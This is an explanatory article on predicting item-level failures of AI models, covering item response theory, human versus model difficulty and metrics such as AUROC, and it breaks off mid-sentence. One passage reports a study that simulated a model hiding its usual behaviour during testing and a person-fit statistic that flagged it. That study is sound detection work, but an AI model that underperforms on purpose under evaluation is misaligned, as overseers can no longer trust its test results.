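# Predicting which items an AI model will get wrong when human difficulty is a poor guide

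## What it means to predict a model's failures item by item

Failure prediction means estimating how likely an AI model is to get each individual question or task wrong. In ordinary benchmarking, researchers instead report the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answered correctly. Most work on failure prediction concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but much of it also applies to models that interpret images or carry out longer tasks on a computer.

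Suppose a company has a model answer 10,000 customer letters a week, and its staff have time to read only 500 of the replies. If the model is right 95% of the time, about 500 replies are wrong, so the staff could in principle read every wrong one. But they can't tell from the accuracy rate which replies are wrong, and 500 replies picked at random would contain only about 25 of the errors.

Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, ran into a version of this shortage. They gave language models Dutch word puzzles in which three clues point to one word, and they worried that some answers they had marked wrong might in fact fit. There were 18,866 different wrong answers, far too many to read. Apart from a few models whose errors they read in full, they checked only the answers that had turned up at least six times, 532 of them, and found three that deserved to count as correct. (The mistakes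 they were hunting lay in the answer key, but they too had to decide where to look.)

Users cannot easily tell where a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of a model answering one prompt correctly, then giving a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A model's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether its users can find out where it is reliable. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better overall but fails at random. The researchers consider the first car safer because its driver knows when to take over.

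### Items, success and model difficulty

An *item* is one question, prompt or task that a model attempts and that someone can score as a success or a failure. A single attempt reveals less than one might think, because language models normally choose their words partly at random, and the same question can bring a right answer one minute and a wrong one the next. The *success probability* of an item is the share of repeated attempts that a given model, run in a given way, gets right. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate it by drawing K answers to the same question and counting:

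$$\hat{s} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{K}$$

One study used 50 answers per question for small models but only 5 for a larger one, which was expensive to run. Using fewer answers makes the estimated probability of success on each question less precise. If the true probability is one half, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.07 with 50 answers and 0.22 with 5.

Small differences in success probability matter when a model has to be right every time. A model with a 0.9 chance of answering an item correctly will get it right four times in a row only 66% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find elementary. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and on close variants of the prompt.

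The words "run in a given way" also matter because a model's settings can change which items it gets wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved anything beyond the first level. With settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense the record of a long session, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. A predictor fitted to the leaderboard set-up would have been badly wrong about the results with these settings.

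*Model difficulty* is how hard an item is for one model or a group of models, as measured from their results. For one model it can simply be the failure rate, one minus the success probability. For a group it can be the share of models that miss the item, which is how Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, scored words in a spelling game across 39 model configurations. (Item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, offers a more careful way of pooling such results.)

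A study of item-level failures can cover one model or many. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) warns that a single model's errors mix the difficulty of the item with the particular weaknesses of that model. These weaknesses are a nuisance when studying the questions, but someone supervising that model needs to find them, and an average over other models may hide them.

### Ways of measuring human difficulty

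*Human difficulty* is how hard an item is for people, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

The most direct measure of human difficulty is the error rate. Tuck and Verma took error rates from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, where players build words from seven letters. They defined a word's difficulty as the share of 10,000 solvers who failed to find it, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.97. These figures need some care because the game offers optional hints. Few researchers have that many solvers. Van Noord and Voors had three people attempt each puzzle, which sorts items into only four levels of difficulty.

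Completion time, meaning how long a competent person needs, is a suitable measure of difficulty for larger jobs such as repairing a program, where most qualified people eventually succeed. It overstates the difficulty of long tasks that need very little thought, such as copying out 500 addresses.

Expert ratings are cheaper, and an expert can give one before anybody has attempted the item, but they are opinions. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) compares an annotator's difficulty ratings for questions about the EU's AI Act with the failures of several AI systems. How useful the ratings looked depended on what counted as a failure. The systems tended to give wrong answers more often on questions rated harder, a moderate relationship, but the ratings had no relationship with whether the systems gave the right references.

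School grade is an even coarser measure of difficulty, because it reflects when a curriculum introduces a topic, and one grade includes both easy and hard questions. Some researchers instead use disagreement between annotators, as *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) does, but people may also disagree because a question is vague.

Different measures of human difficulty can give very different results for the same item. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand is primary-school material, but it takes several minutes and many adults would make a mistake. When "human difficulty" fails to predict a model's errors in a study, that result therefore applies only to the measure used, and another might have predicted them better.

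### Easy and hard, for people and for models

Cutting both scales into easy and hard gives four combinations, and each calls for a different kind of review.

Some items, such as naming the capital of Italy, are easy for both people and models. Testing a small random sample of these is enough, mainly to catch unexpected failures.

Other items are hard for people and easy for models. Calculating the interest on a loan with a changing rate might be one. Reviewers who rely on their own sense of difficulty will spend many hours confirming correct answers on these items. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three people missed.

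Reviewers who look for items that people find hard will overlook those that are easy for people but hard for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports on 85 visual puzzles on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Five of the puzzles involved counting the loops in a tangled drawing, and none of the six models solved any of them. The same can happen with everyday words. In the Spelling Bee, 83% to 91% of solvers found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. People can check such errors quickly, often at a glance.

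In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) suggest sending precisely these cases to people. They studied 17 fairly small open models that graded news summaries, and called a case hard when the grades were far from a fitted statistical model's predictions. For factual consistency with the source, 74.7% of cases were hard for the models and 50.8% for people. They drew the line between easy and hard at each group's median, so about half of all cases had to count as hard however good the graders were. The figures therefore show where the difficulty falls but not how much of it there is.

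The last group contains items that are hard for both people and the model, such as reading the date on a badly faded letter. A reviewer may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a plausible wrong date will probably go unnoticed. Sending the item to a person achieves little unless that person has special knowledge, more time or another source to check against.

Items move between these groups as models improve. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that six frontier models are strong at recognition and counting, and that GPT-6 Astra reaches human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. Researchers also choose which items to include. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it, so their collection shows that models fail on some items humans find easy, but not how common such failures are in ordinary use.

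### A worked example

The eight items below are invented. The second column gives the share of people who get the item wrong, and the third gives the number of times a model failed it in ten trial attempts. The last column records one more answer, which the model gave to a user.

| Item | People wrong | Model wrong, of 10 | Delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Italy | 2% | 0 | right |
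| Count the loops in a tangled drawing | 5% | 8 | wrong |
| Match a silhouette to its object | 10% | 7 | wrong |
| Add up a short shopping bill | 15% | 1 | right |
| Work out interest on a loan with a changing rate | 60% | 2 | right |
| Decide which of two lease clauses prevails | 75% | 3 | wrong |
| Name the composer of a forgotten film score | 85% | 6 | right |
| Read the date on a faded letter | 95% | 9 | wrong |

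*Spearman correlation* measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is identical, −1 when one order reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To compute it, rank the items on each scale, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and insert the squares into

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of items. The loops do most of the damage: they rank second from the bottom in difficulty for people and second from the top for the model, a difference of 5. The squared differences add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/504, or about 0.40. The two scales are related, but loosely.

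Suppose a reviewer can check three answers. If they check the three items ranked hardest for humans, which are the letter, the film score and the lease, they find two of the four errors. If they check the three ranked hardest for the model, which are the letter, the loops and the silhouette, they find three. Only the letter is on both lists. Checking three answers at random would find 1.5 errors on average.

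*AUROC* measures how good a ranking is without fixing how many answers the reviewer can check. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four failures and four successes make 16 pairs. Model difficulty ranks the failure higher in 15 of them, for an AUROC of 0.94. The exception pairs an unexpected failure, the lease, with an unexpected success, the film score. Human difficulty ranks the failure higher in only 9 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.56.

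*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the trial failure rates are used as forecasts, they add up to 3.6 expected failures. The model produced 4, which is as close as can be expected with eight items. Halving every forecast would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but lower the expected total to 1.8. The halved forecasts would still be good enough for a reviewer who only wants to know what to read first, but not for a manager deciding whether some answers can go out unread.

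The *base rate* is the share of all items on which the model fails, here 4 in 8. Most useful systems fail far less often, which makes a flag from the same predictor less likely to be correct. If a predictor flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes, then at a base rate of 50%, 80% of the answers it flags are wrong. At a base rate of 2%, a thousand answers contain 20 failures, and the predictor flags 16 of them along with 196 correct answers, so only about 1 in 13 flagged answers is wrong. The predictor's AUROC is the same in both cases because AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

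The example makes model difficulty look more useful than it is in one respect. Measuring it required running each item ten times and already knowing the right answer, and someone who knows the right answer doesn't need a reviewer. On new items the third column is missing, so a failure predictor has to estimate it from other information.

### Before, during and after the answer

The information available to a predictor depends on when it makes its prediction. Before the model answers, a predictor can use only the item and, if it has access to the model's internals, the model's state after reading the item. Lugoloobi and colleagues predict at this stage, using small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. So does an *assessor*, a separate predictor that estimates whether the model will succeed without seeing its answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues bar assessors from using the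 model's output, partly because this avoids running the model where it will predictably fail, and partly because a persuasive wrong answer then cannot affect the assessor's estimate. One can also ask the model itself how hard an item is. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of economics exam tasks without solving them. They recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to their success.

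While the model is answering, each word adds evidence about whether the answer will be wrong, including the probability the model gave that word and the length of its reasoning so far. A supervisor can still stop the run at this stage, but part of the computation has already been done.

The most information is available after the model has answered. A second model can check the answer, a computer can run any code in it, or the first model can answer again to test whether the results agree. But by then an agent may have already sent an email or deleted a file. Comparing AUROC between predictors used at different stages is also unfair, because a high score is easier to reach when the predictor has the finished answer.

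### The order of work

The first step is to measure model difficulty on items with known answers, with the model set up as it will be in use. Comparing the results with human difficulty shows whether reviewers' own sense of what is hard would have led them to the same failures. If so, they may not need a more elaborate method. If not, the next step is to choose signals that will be available for new items while someone can still act on them, and to test the resulting predictor on items that weren't used to build it. The predictor should be used to allocate reviewers' time only if it passes that test, and the allocation has to account for who can judge the selected items.

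## Estimating item difficulty from models' answers

The simplest measure of how hard an item is for models is the share of models that get it wrong, but this is misleading when different models have tried different items. Suppose only strong models tried a tax question, only weak models tried a geography question, and half of each group got their question wrong. The tax question is harder, although the failure rates are equal.

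Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by taking account of how able each item's test-takers were. Examiners have long used it for tests taken by people, and AI researchers now use it with AI models as the test-takers. (Statisticians call their equations models too. Below, "model" on its own always means an AI model.)

### The response matrix

Estimating item difficulty starts with a response matrix, which has a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a success rate if the model tried the item several times.

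Running thousands of models is expensive, so many researchers take their matrix of answers from a public leaderboard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which published results for openly released models. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, ran only 12 models on most of their benchmarks. They chose models from across a public ranking so that some would get easy items wrong and some would get hard items right, and gave each model up to 32 attempts at an item.

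Researchers usually delete items on which every model had the same result, because these items cannot help to tell models apart. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with its matrix of 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, and *Messier* (2026) does the same for AI agent tasks. But someone supervising a model should keep a list of the items that every model failed, since these are the surest failures in the matrix.

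### The Rasch model

The simplest version of IRT is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and computes the probability of a correct answer from the gap between them:

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

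A model of ability 1.0 has a 0.82 chance of correctly answering an easy item of difficulty −0.5, where the gap between ability and difficulty is 1.5. The chance falls to 0.27 on a hard item of difficulty 2.0, where the gap is −1.

The forecasts depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change them. Researchers have to choose a zero point for the scale, commonly by setting the average ability to 0. A difficulty of 2.0 in one study therefore can't be compared directly with a 2.0 in another study that used different models.

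### Discrimination, guessing and a ceiling

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a *discrimination* a for each item, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

If both items in the example have a discrimination of 2, the model's chance of answering the hard item correctly falls from 0.27 to 0.12, and its chance on the easy one rises from 0.82 to 0.95. On an item with a discrimination close to 0, strong models do only slightly better than weak ones.

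The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

With four answer options, c might be 0.25, which raises the chance of a correct answer on the hard item from 0.12 to 0.34. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also use a fourth parameter, which limits even the best models' chance of success. An item with a mistake in its answer key, for example, could have a low limit.

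Researchers disagree about how many of these parameters are worth including. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all of them. Guessing and ceiling parameters rarely improved the fit. Sun and colleagues compared the Rasch model with the 2PL using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the Rasch model did better on 21 of 25 benchmarks. The number of models probably explains much of the difference, since answers from 192 models are enough to estimate a second parameter for every item, while answers from 12 usually aren't.

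### Fitting the two scales together

The models' abilities and the items' difficulties are both unknown at the start. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a procedure that alternates between estimating the two. It starts from rough values, holds the item values fixed and finds the abilities that best fit the observed answers. Then it holds those abilities fixed and finds the item values that best fit the answers. After rescaling, it repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

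For the Rasch model, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and one of them solved the item. Then b has to satisfy

$$\sigma(-1-b) + \sigma(0-b) + \sigma(1-b) = 1$$

which gives b ≈ 0.80. If two had solved it, b would be −0.80. If none had, no finite number would do, and that is the technical reason for deleting such items. (The alternative is to add a *prior*, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, which keeps the estimate finite.)

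The basic Rasch model estimates an item's difficulty from how many AI models solved it, regardless of which ones did. When every AI model has answered every item equally often, it therefore ranks the items exactly as their failure rates do. Unlike failure rates, the Rasch model also predicts how likely each AI model is to solve each item, and it treats gaps in the matrix of answers fairly. Getting a different ranking from a complete matrix requires a richer version, such as the 2PL.

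In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) avoid estimating every ability separately because each additional model adds another unknown ability, so the item estimates can remain inaccurate however many models there are. Marginal maximum likelihood instead averages over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values, which also shows how uncertain they are, but according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020), the computation it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns. Variational inference is a faster approximation, and Zhou and colleagues train a neural network to produce the values.

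A fitted matrix should also predict answers that were left out of the fit. Zhou and colleagues held back some of the answers that 12 models had given to 41,871 items. Their network predicted these with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for conventional ways of fitting the same four-parameter formula. This is a good score, but the fit had used other answers to the same items and other answers by the same models.

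Leaving out whole models when estimating difficulty more closely matches the task of predicting a new model's errors. Kordi and colleagues sorted their items into ten bins by Rasch difficulty, then tested Qwen3 models that they had left out of the fit. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. The difficulties therefore carried over to new models on average, though many individual items could still be in the wrong bin.

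An evaluator can run a new model on some of the items and estimate its ability from the answers, holding the item difficulties fixed. The evaluator can then use the ability estimate and the difficulties to compute the model's probability of answering each remaining item correctly.

### One order of difficulty for all models

The Rasch model assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. If a tax question is harder than a geography question for one AI model, it must also be harder for every other one.

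Before fitting anything, Sun and colleagues checked how consistently items that were easier overall were also easier for each model. They ranked each benchmark's items by overall success and counted how often a model did worse on the easier item of a pair. This happened in 6% of comparisons on ZebraLogic (a set of logic puzzles), 25% on GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and 29% on one set of deduction problems. They were willing to accept up to 30%. Some of these reversals are due to chance, because the models had only four attempts at each of these items.

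Giving each item its own discrimination, as the 2PL does, relaxes the assumption a little, because which of two items is harder can then depend on the model's ability. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A model of ability −1 has a 0.38 chance of answering the first correctly and a 0.05 chance on the second, while a model of ability 2 has chances of 0.73 and 0.95. But the 2PL still puts the models in the same order on every item, because the model with the higher ability always has the better chance, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*.

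Their data cover 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model answered 3,253 items correctly, and a much larger DeepSeek model answered 3,239 correctly. The Rasch model would give these two nearly equal abilities, and so nearly the same forecast on each item, but on 2,158 items, more than a third of the total, one of them was right and the other wrong.

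Patterns in a model's *residuals*, the actual results minus the forecasts, show what the shared order misses. If the model of ability 1.0 misses the easy item from the worked example, the residual is 0 − 0.82 = −0.82. One such miss means little, since it should happen 18% of the time. But if the model misses nine out of ten similar items, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of doing that badly is less than two in a million if the answers are independent. A predictor for one model needs to learn these patterns because the pooled difficulties contain only what the models have in common.

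Some patterns in the residuals can't be used to predict which new items a model will get wrong. In a BIG-Bench Hard task called Web of Lies, a model named BgGPT got all 122 items right whose correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong whose correct answer was "No". A model named Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. These residuals are very large, but a supervisor can't use them to sort new items in advance without knowing whether the correct answer is "Yes". The supervisor could still learn not to trust either model's answers to such questions. Luo and colleagues also found that patterns of this kind were stronger when the evaluator scored the labels of the options, such as A or B, than when it scored the text of the options under the same prompt, so some of a model's apparent weakness can come from the scoring method.

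Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add up a model's residuals into a *person-fit* statistic, which is low when the model fails easy items and passes hard ones. They told models to be extra cautious on only some of the items, to imitate a model that hides its usual behaviour during a test. The statistic flagged at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. A low score suggests that the pooled difficulties describe the model badly, so they may not predict its failures well.

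### Several abilities instead of one

Multidimensional IRT gives each model more than one ability. With two abilities, the formula becomes

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b)$$

where the two values of a state how much the item draws on each ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 in arithmetic and −1 in recalling facts. With b = 0 and a weight of 1 on the relevant ability, its chance is 0.88 on an arithmetic item and 0.27 on a factual one. A model with the two abilities swapped would find the factual item easier, so the items no longer have a single order.

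Safety benchmarks need more than one ability score per model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in ability across their eight benchmarks, while three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context) explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that only looked harmful.

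Estimating separate abilities for each model improves predictions less on tests of knowledge. Paquin and Jain estimated the abilities of 1,000 models separately for the science and non-science parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, so a model good at one part was nearly always good at the other. Using two abilities still predicted held-out answers better than using one.

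Luo and colleagues place models and items as points on a map and subtract the distance between them:

$$P = \sigma(\theta + \beta - \lVert z - w \rVert)$$

Here β is the item's easiness, z the position of the model and w the position of the item, so a model does better on items close to it than its overall ability suggests. The researchers tested this on 100 models, starting from a version that already adjusted separately for how each model did on each task and type of correct answer. Adding the map lowered the log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, from 0.354 to 0.332, with improvement in all ten tests. The gain is modest, but it shows that models have item-level patterns of success and error that neither the task nor the type of correct answer explains.

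All these forms of IRT also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. Items that share a passage or a question are an obvious case. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had models grade many pupils' answers to the same question, and added a term for how well each model handled that question.

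### From human crowds to leaderboards

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought IRT to language processing and estimated the item values from people's answers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019), by the same researchers, used answers from many neural networks instead, which made much larger datasets practical. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) applied IRT to machine-learning classifiers. The software library *py-irt* (2022), which Kordi and colleagues use, made IRT models easier to fit at scale.

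Most of the later interest in estimating item difficulty arose because testing models is expensive. An item is most informative about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of solving it, and more so if the item's discrimination is high. tinyBenchmarks (2024) and metabench (2025) selected such items to cut leaderboards to 1–3% of their original size, and Fluid Benchmarking (2025) selects each item based on the model's previous answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on several safety benchmarks from only about ten well-chosen items.

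A short test can estimate a total score well even if many individual difficulties are somewhat wrong, because the errors partly cancel. They don't cancel when someone uses the difficulties to decide which answers to review, because each decision is about a single item.

### How reliable the difficulties are

AI benchmarks usually have many items and few models, so researchers must estimate each item's difficulty from few answers. A school exam, by contrast, may have thousands of candidates and fifty questions.

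The standard error of a Rasch difficulty estimated from one answer by each of N models is roughly 2/√N in the best case, when every model has about an even chance of getting the item right. That is 0.06 with 1,000 models, 0.20 with 100 and 0.58 with 12. An error of 0.58 can turn a forecast of 0.50 into 0.36 or 0.64. With 12 models, there are also at most 13 possible difficulty estimates, because the number of correct answers runs from 0 to 12.

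Studies that divide the models into two groups and fit each group separately show the same dependence. Paquin and Jain obtained a correlation of 0.992 between the difficulties from two sets of 500 models. Cong and colleagues, with only 17 models to divide, obtained 0.79. Their estimates of the models' abilities were much steadier, at 0.99, because each model had graded many answers. A small group of models can therefore be enough to compare the models but too few to measure individual items well.

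Sun and colleagues report higher agreement with just 12 models. When they refit the difficulties with one model left out, the results correlated with the original difficulties at 0.97 or more, on average. But each refit shared 11 models with the original, so this is a much easier test than comparing two separate halves. The repeated attempts reduced the noise in each model's success rate, but they could not make the 12 models more representative of other models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models also covered only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both halves contained closely related models, and different items might be hard for an unrelated model.

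Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half of their models, then estimated the discrimination of those items in the other half. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. With priors that discouraged extreme values, they kept 68%.

The broadest test is *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026). They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and fitted them with four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and the neural network of Zhou and colleagues. Because they had set the true values, they could measure each tool's error. Across 18,000 conditions,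 they found that the classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

These results support using IRT difficulties item by item when they come from a large and varied set of models. With only a dozen or two models, sorting items into broad difficulty bands is safer than relying on each number, and even a ranking of the models needs a check. One check, which Cong and colleagues ran, is to generate artificial answers from the fitted values, fit the IRT model to those answers, and compare the new values with the original ones. Their recovered difficulties had a correlation of 0.90 with the originals. Another safeguard is to report uncertainty, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds to the neural estimator.

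Even a precise difficulty estimate applies only to the version of the item that was tested. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translations of the same questions and finds that their difficulty rankings under the Rasch model correlate at only about 0.5 between languages.

### Getting more from each model

Takayama and Shimizu try to make up for a shortage of models by taking more information from each. On a multiple-choice item, some models reveal the probability they give to every option. If one model gives the right option 0.55 and another gives it 0.95, an ordinary response matrix records 1 for both. *Fractional-response IRT* enters the probabilities themselves. For a probability q on the right option and a forecast P from the 2PL, it chooses the abilities and item values that make the sum of

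$$q\log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

over all cells as large as possible. When q is 0 or 1, this is the usual calculation, so the same fit can include models that give only right or wrong answers.

In their simulations, which started with 100 models with only right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item values slightly more than adding another 100 right-or-wrong models. The benefit depends on the probabilities being less noisy than single answers, which the researchers built into the simulation. Adding a few right-or-wrong models to a set that already had probabilities made the item values worse at first.

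Takayama and Shimizu found another problem with real data when they combined MMLU results from two leaderboards. The 22 models that appeared in both tended to look more able in the one that recorded right and wrong answers, largely because a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 gets full marks if every other option has a lower probability. The method is therefore useful for measuring multiple-choice items with a limited number of open models, all tested in the same way. It is less useful for models that reason at length before they answer, since they have no direct probability for the final option, or for models whose providers withhold the probabilities.

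### Items that no model has tried

All of these methods estimate an item's difficulty from its column in the response matrix, which is empty for a new item. If the fit includes a prior centred on 0, every new item gets a difficulty of 0. The forecast for a given model is then the same on every new item, so the AUROC is 0.5. The network of Zhou and colleagues represents each item only by an identifier, so it needs retraining before it can handle a new one.

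The supervisor could run a panel of other models on the new item, but doesn't have the correct answer needed to mark their responses.

The wording of an item is available in advance, but it is a limited guide to difficulty. Paquin and Jain used a small language model to turn each MMLU question and its options into an embedding, then predicted difficulty from the embeddings. These predictions explained 13% of the variation in difficulty between items, about as much as the subject alone. Some researchers extend IRT with ratings of a task's demands, which gives a new item a provisional difficulty. Human judgements of difficulty can also be collected in advance, but Kordi and colleagues found that most of the human measures they tried had little relation to the difficulties they estimated from models.

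## Whether humans and models find the same items hard

A supervisor often has some idea how hard a new item is for people before any model has attempted it. If models failed on the same items as people, the supervisor could decide what to check from human difficulty alone. Researchers have found correlations between human and model difficulty ranging from about −0.3 to about 0.9. Much of the spread comes from how they measured human difficulty and which items they chose.

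### School grade, length and reasoning steps

Kordi and colleagues compared the Rasch difficulties they estimated from thousands of leaderboard models with the measures of human difficulty that usually come with a dataset. They had the length of the question and answer for every dataset. They also had the number of reasoning steps for GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and a school grade or level for several datasets. ARC, a set of school science questions, had the most measures, with a grade, an expert rating of easy, medium or hard, and ratings on two scales from education research that run from simple recall up to evaluation or extended thinking.

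Most of the Spearman correlations lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was consistent across datasets. The number of steps had almost no relation to model difficulty in MATH (−0.08). In MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models (−0.28).

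A question's grade level can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was in the easiest tenth.

A high-school statistics question, also in the hardest tenth, asks how many people a pollster must survey for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 1,536.6, which must be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. The "high school" label doesn't reflect how easy it is to pick that wrong answer.

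Noise in the model difficulties can't explain the low correlations. When the researchers refitted the Rasch model with a random quarter of the AI models, the ranking of the questions hardly changed (correlations of 0.998 or more). Wrong answer keys account for few of the hard questions, since only five questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K (less than 4%) were mislabelled.

The evidence on human difficulty is weaker, because the researchers had no records of people attempting these questions and some of the labels could barely vary. The leaderboard used only the hardest of MATH's five levels, and MMLU-Pro's labels distinguish only high school from college. The study is therefore good evidence against predicting a model's failures from grade or length, but weaker evidence about whether models fail on the questions that people actually get wrong.

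### Exam questions tried out on students

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions that examiners had already tried out on real students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question. The SAT questions were rated only as easy, medium or hard.

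The researchers gave the questions to 21 models, from the small and old Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate how hard each question was for the models. The table gives the correlations between these estimates and the questions' difficulty for students.

| Exam | Questions | Correlation | All questions: solved by over 90% of models | Hardest third for students: solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for students: failed by most models |
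|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

On the medical exam, student difficulty was nearly useless for predicting which questions the models would get wrong. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70.4% of the questions that students found hardest, and about 78% of the rest, a figure calculated by subtraction. A reviewer who concentrated on the hard questions would mostly read correct answers.

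On the other three exams, human difficulty is a better guide than the correlations suggest. In SAT maths, 32% of the questions in the hardest third for students were solved by nearly all the models, compared with about 66% of the remaining questions. The figures were 22% and 42% for Cambridge reading, and 26% and 56% for SAT reading and writing. (The figures for the remaining questions are derived by subtraction, assuming that the hardest third is exactly a third of the questions.) Nearly every model could solve a question hard for students only about half as often as one of the others, which is useful to know even with a correlation of 0.3.

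### Tasks that take people longer

The strongest agreement between human and model difficulty comes from software work, where researchers have measured human difficulty by completion time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) studied 170 tasks at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to say which of four files is a shell script, and one of the longest, at about eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

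For most tasks, METR timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times. The agents' average success rate fell steadily as the logarithm of human time rose, with a correlation of about −0.9, so human time explained about 83% of the variation.

The researchers also fitted a curve for each agent:

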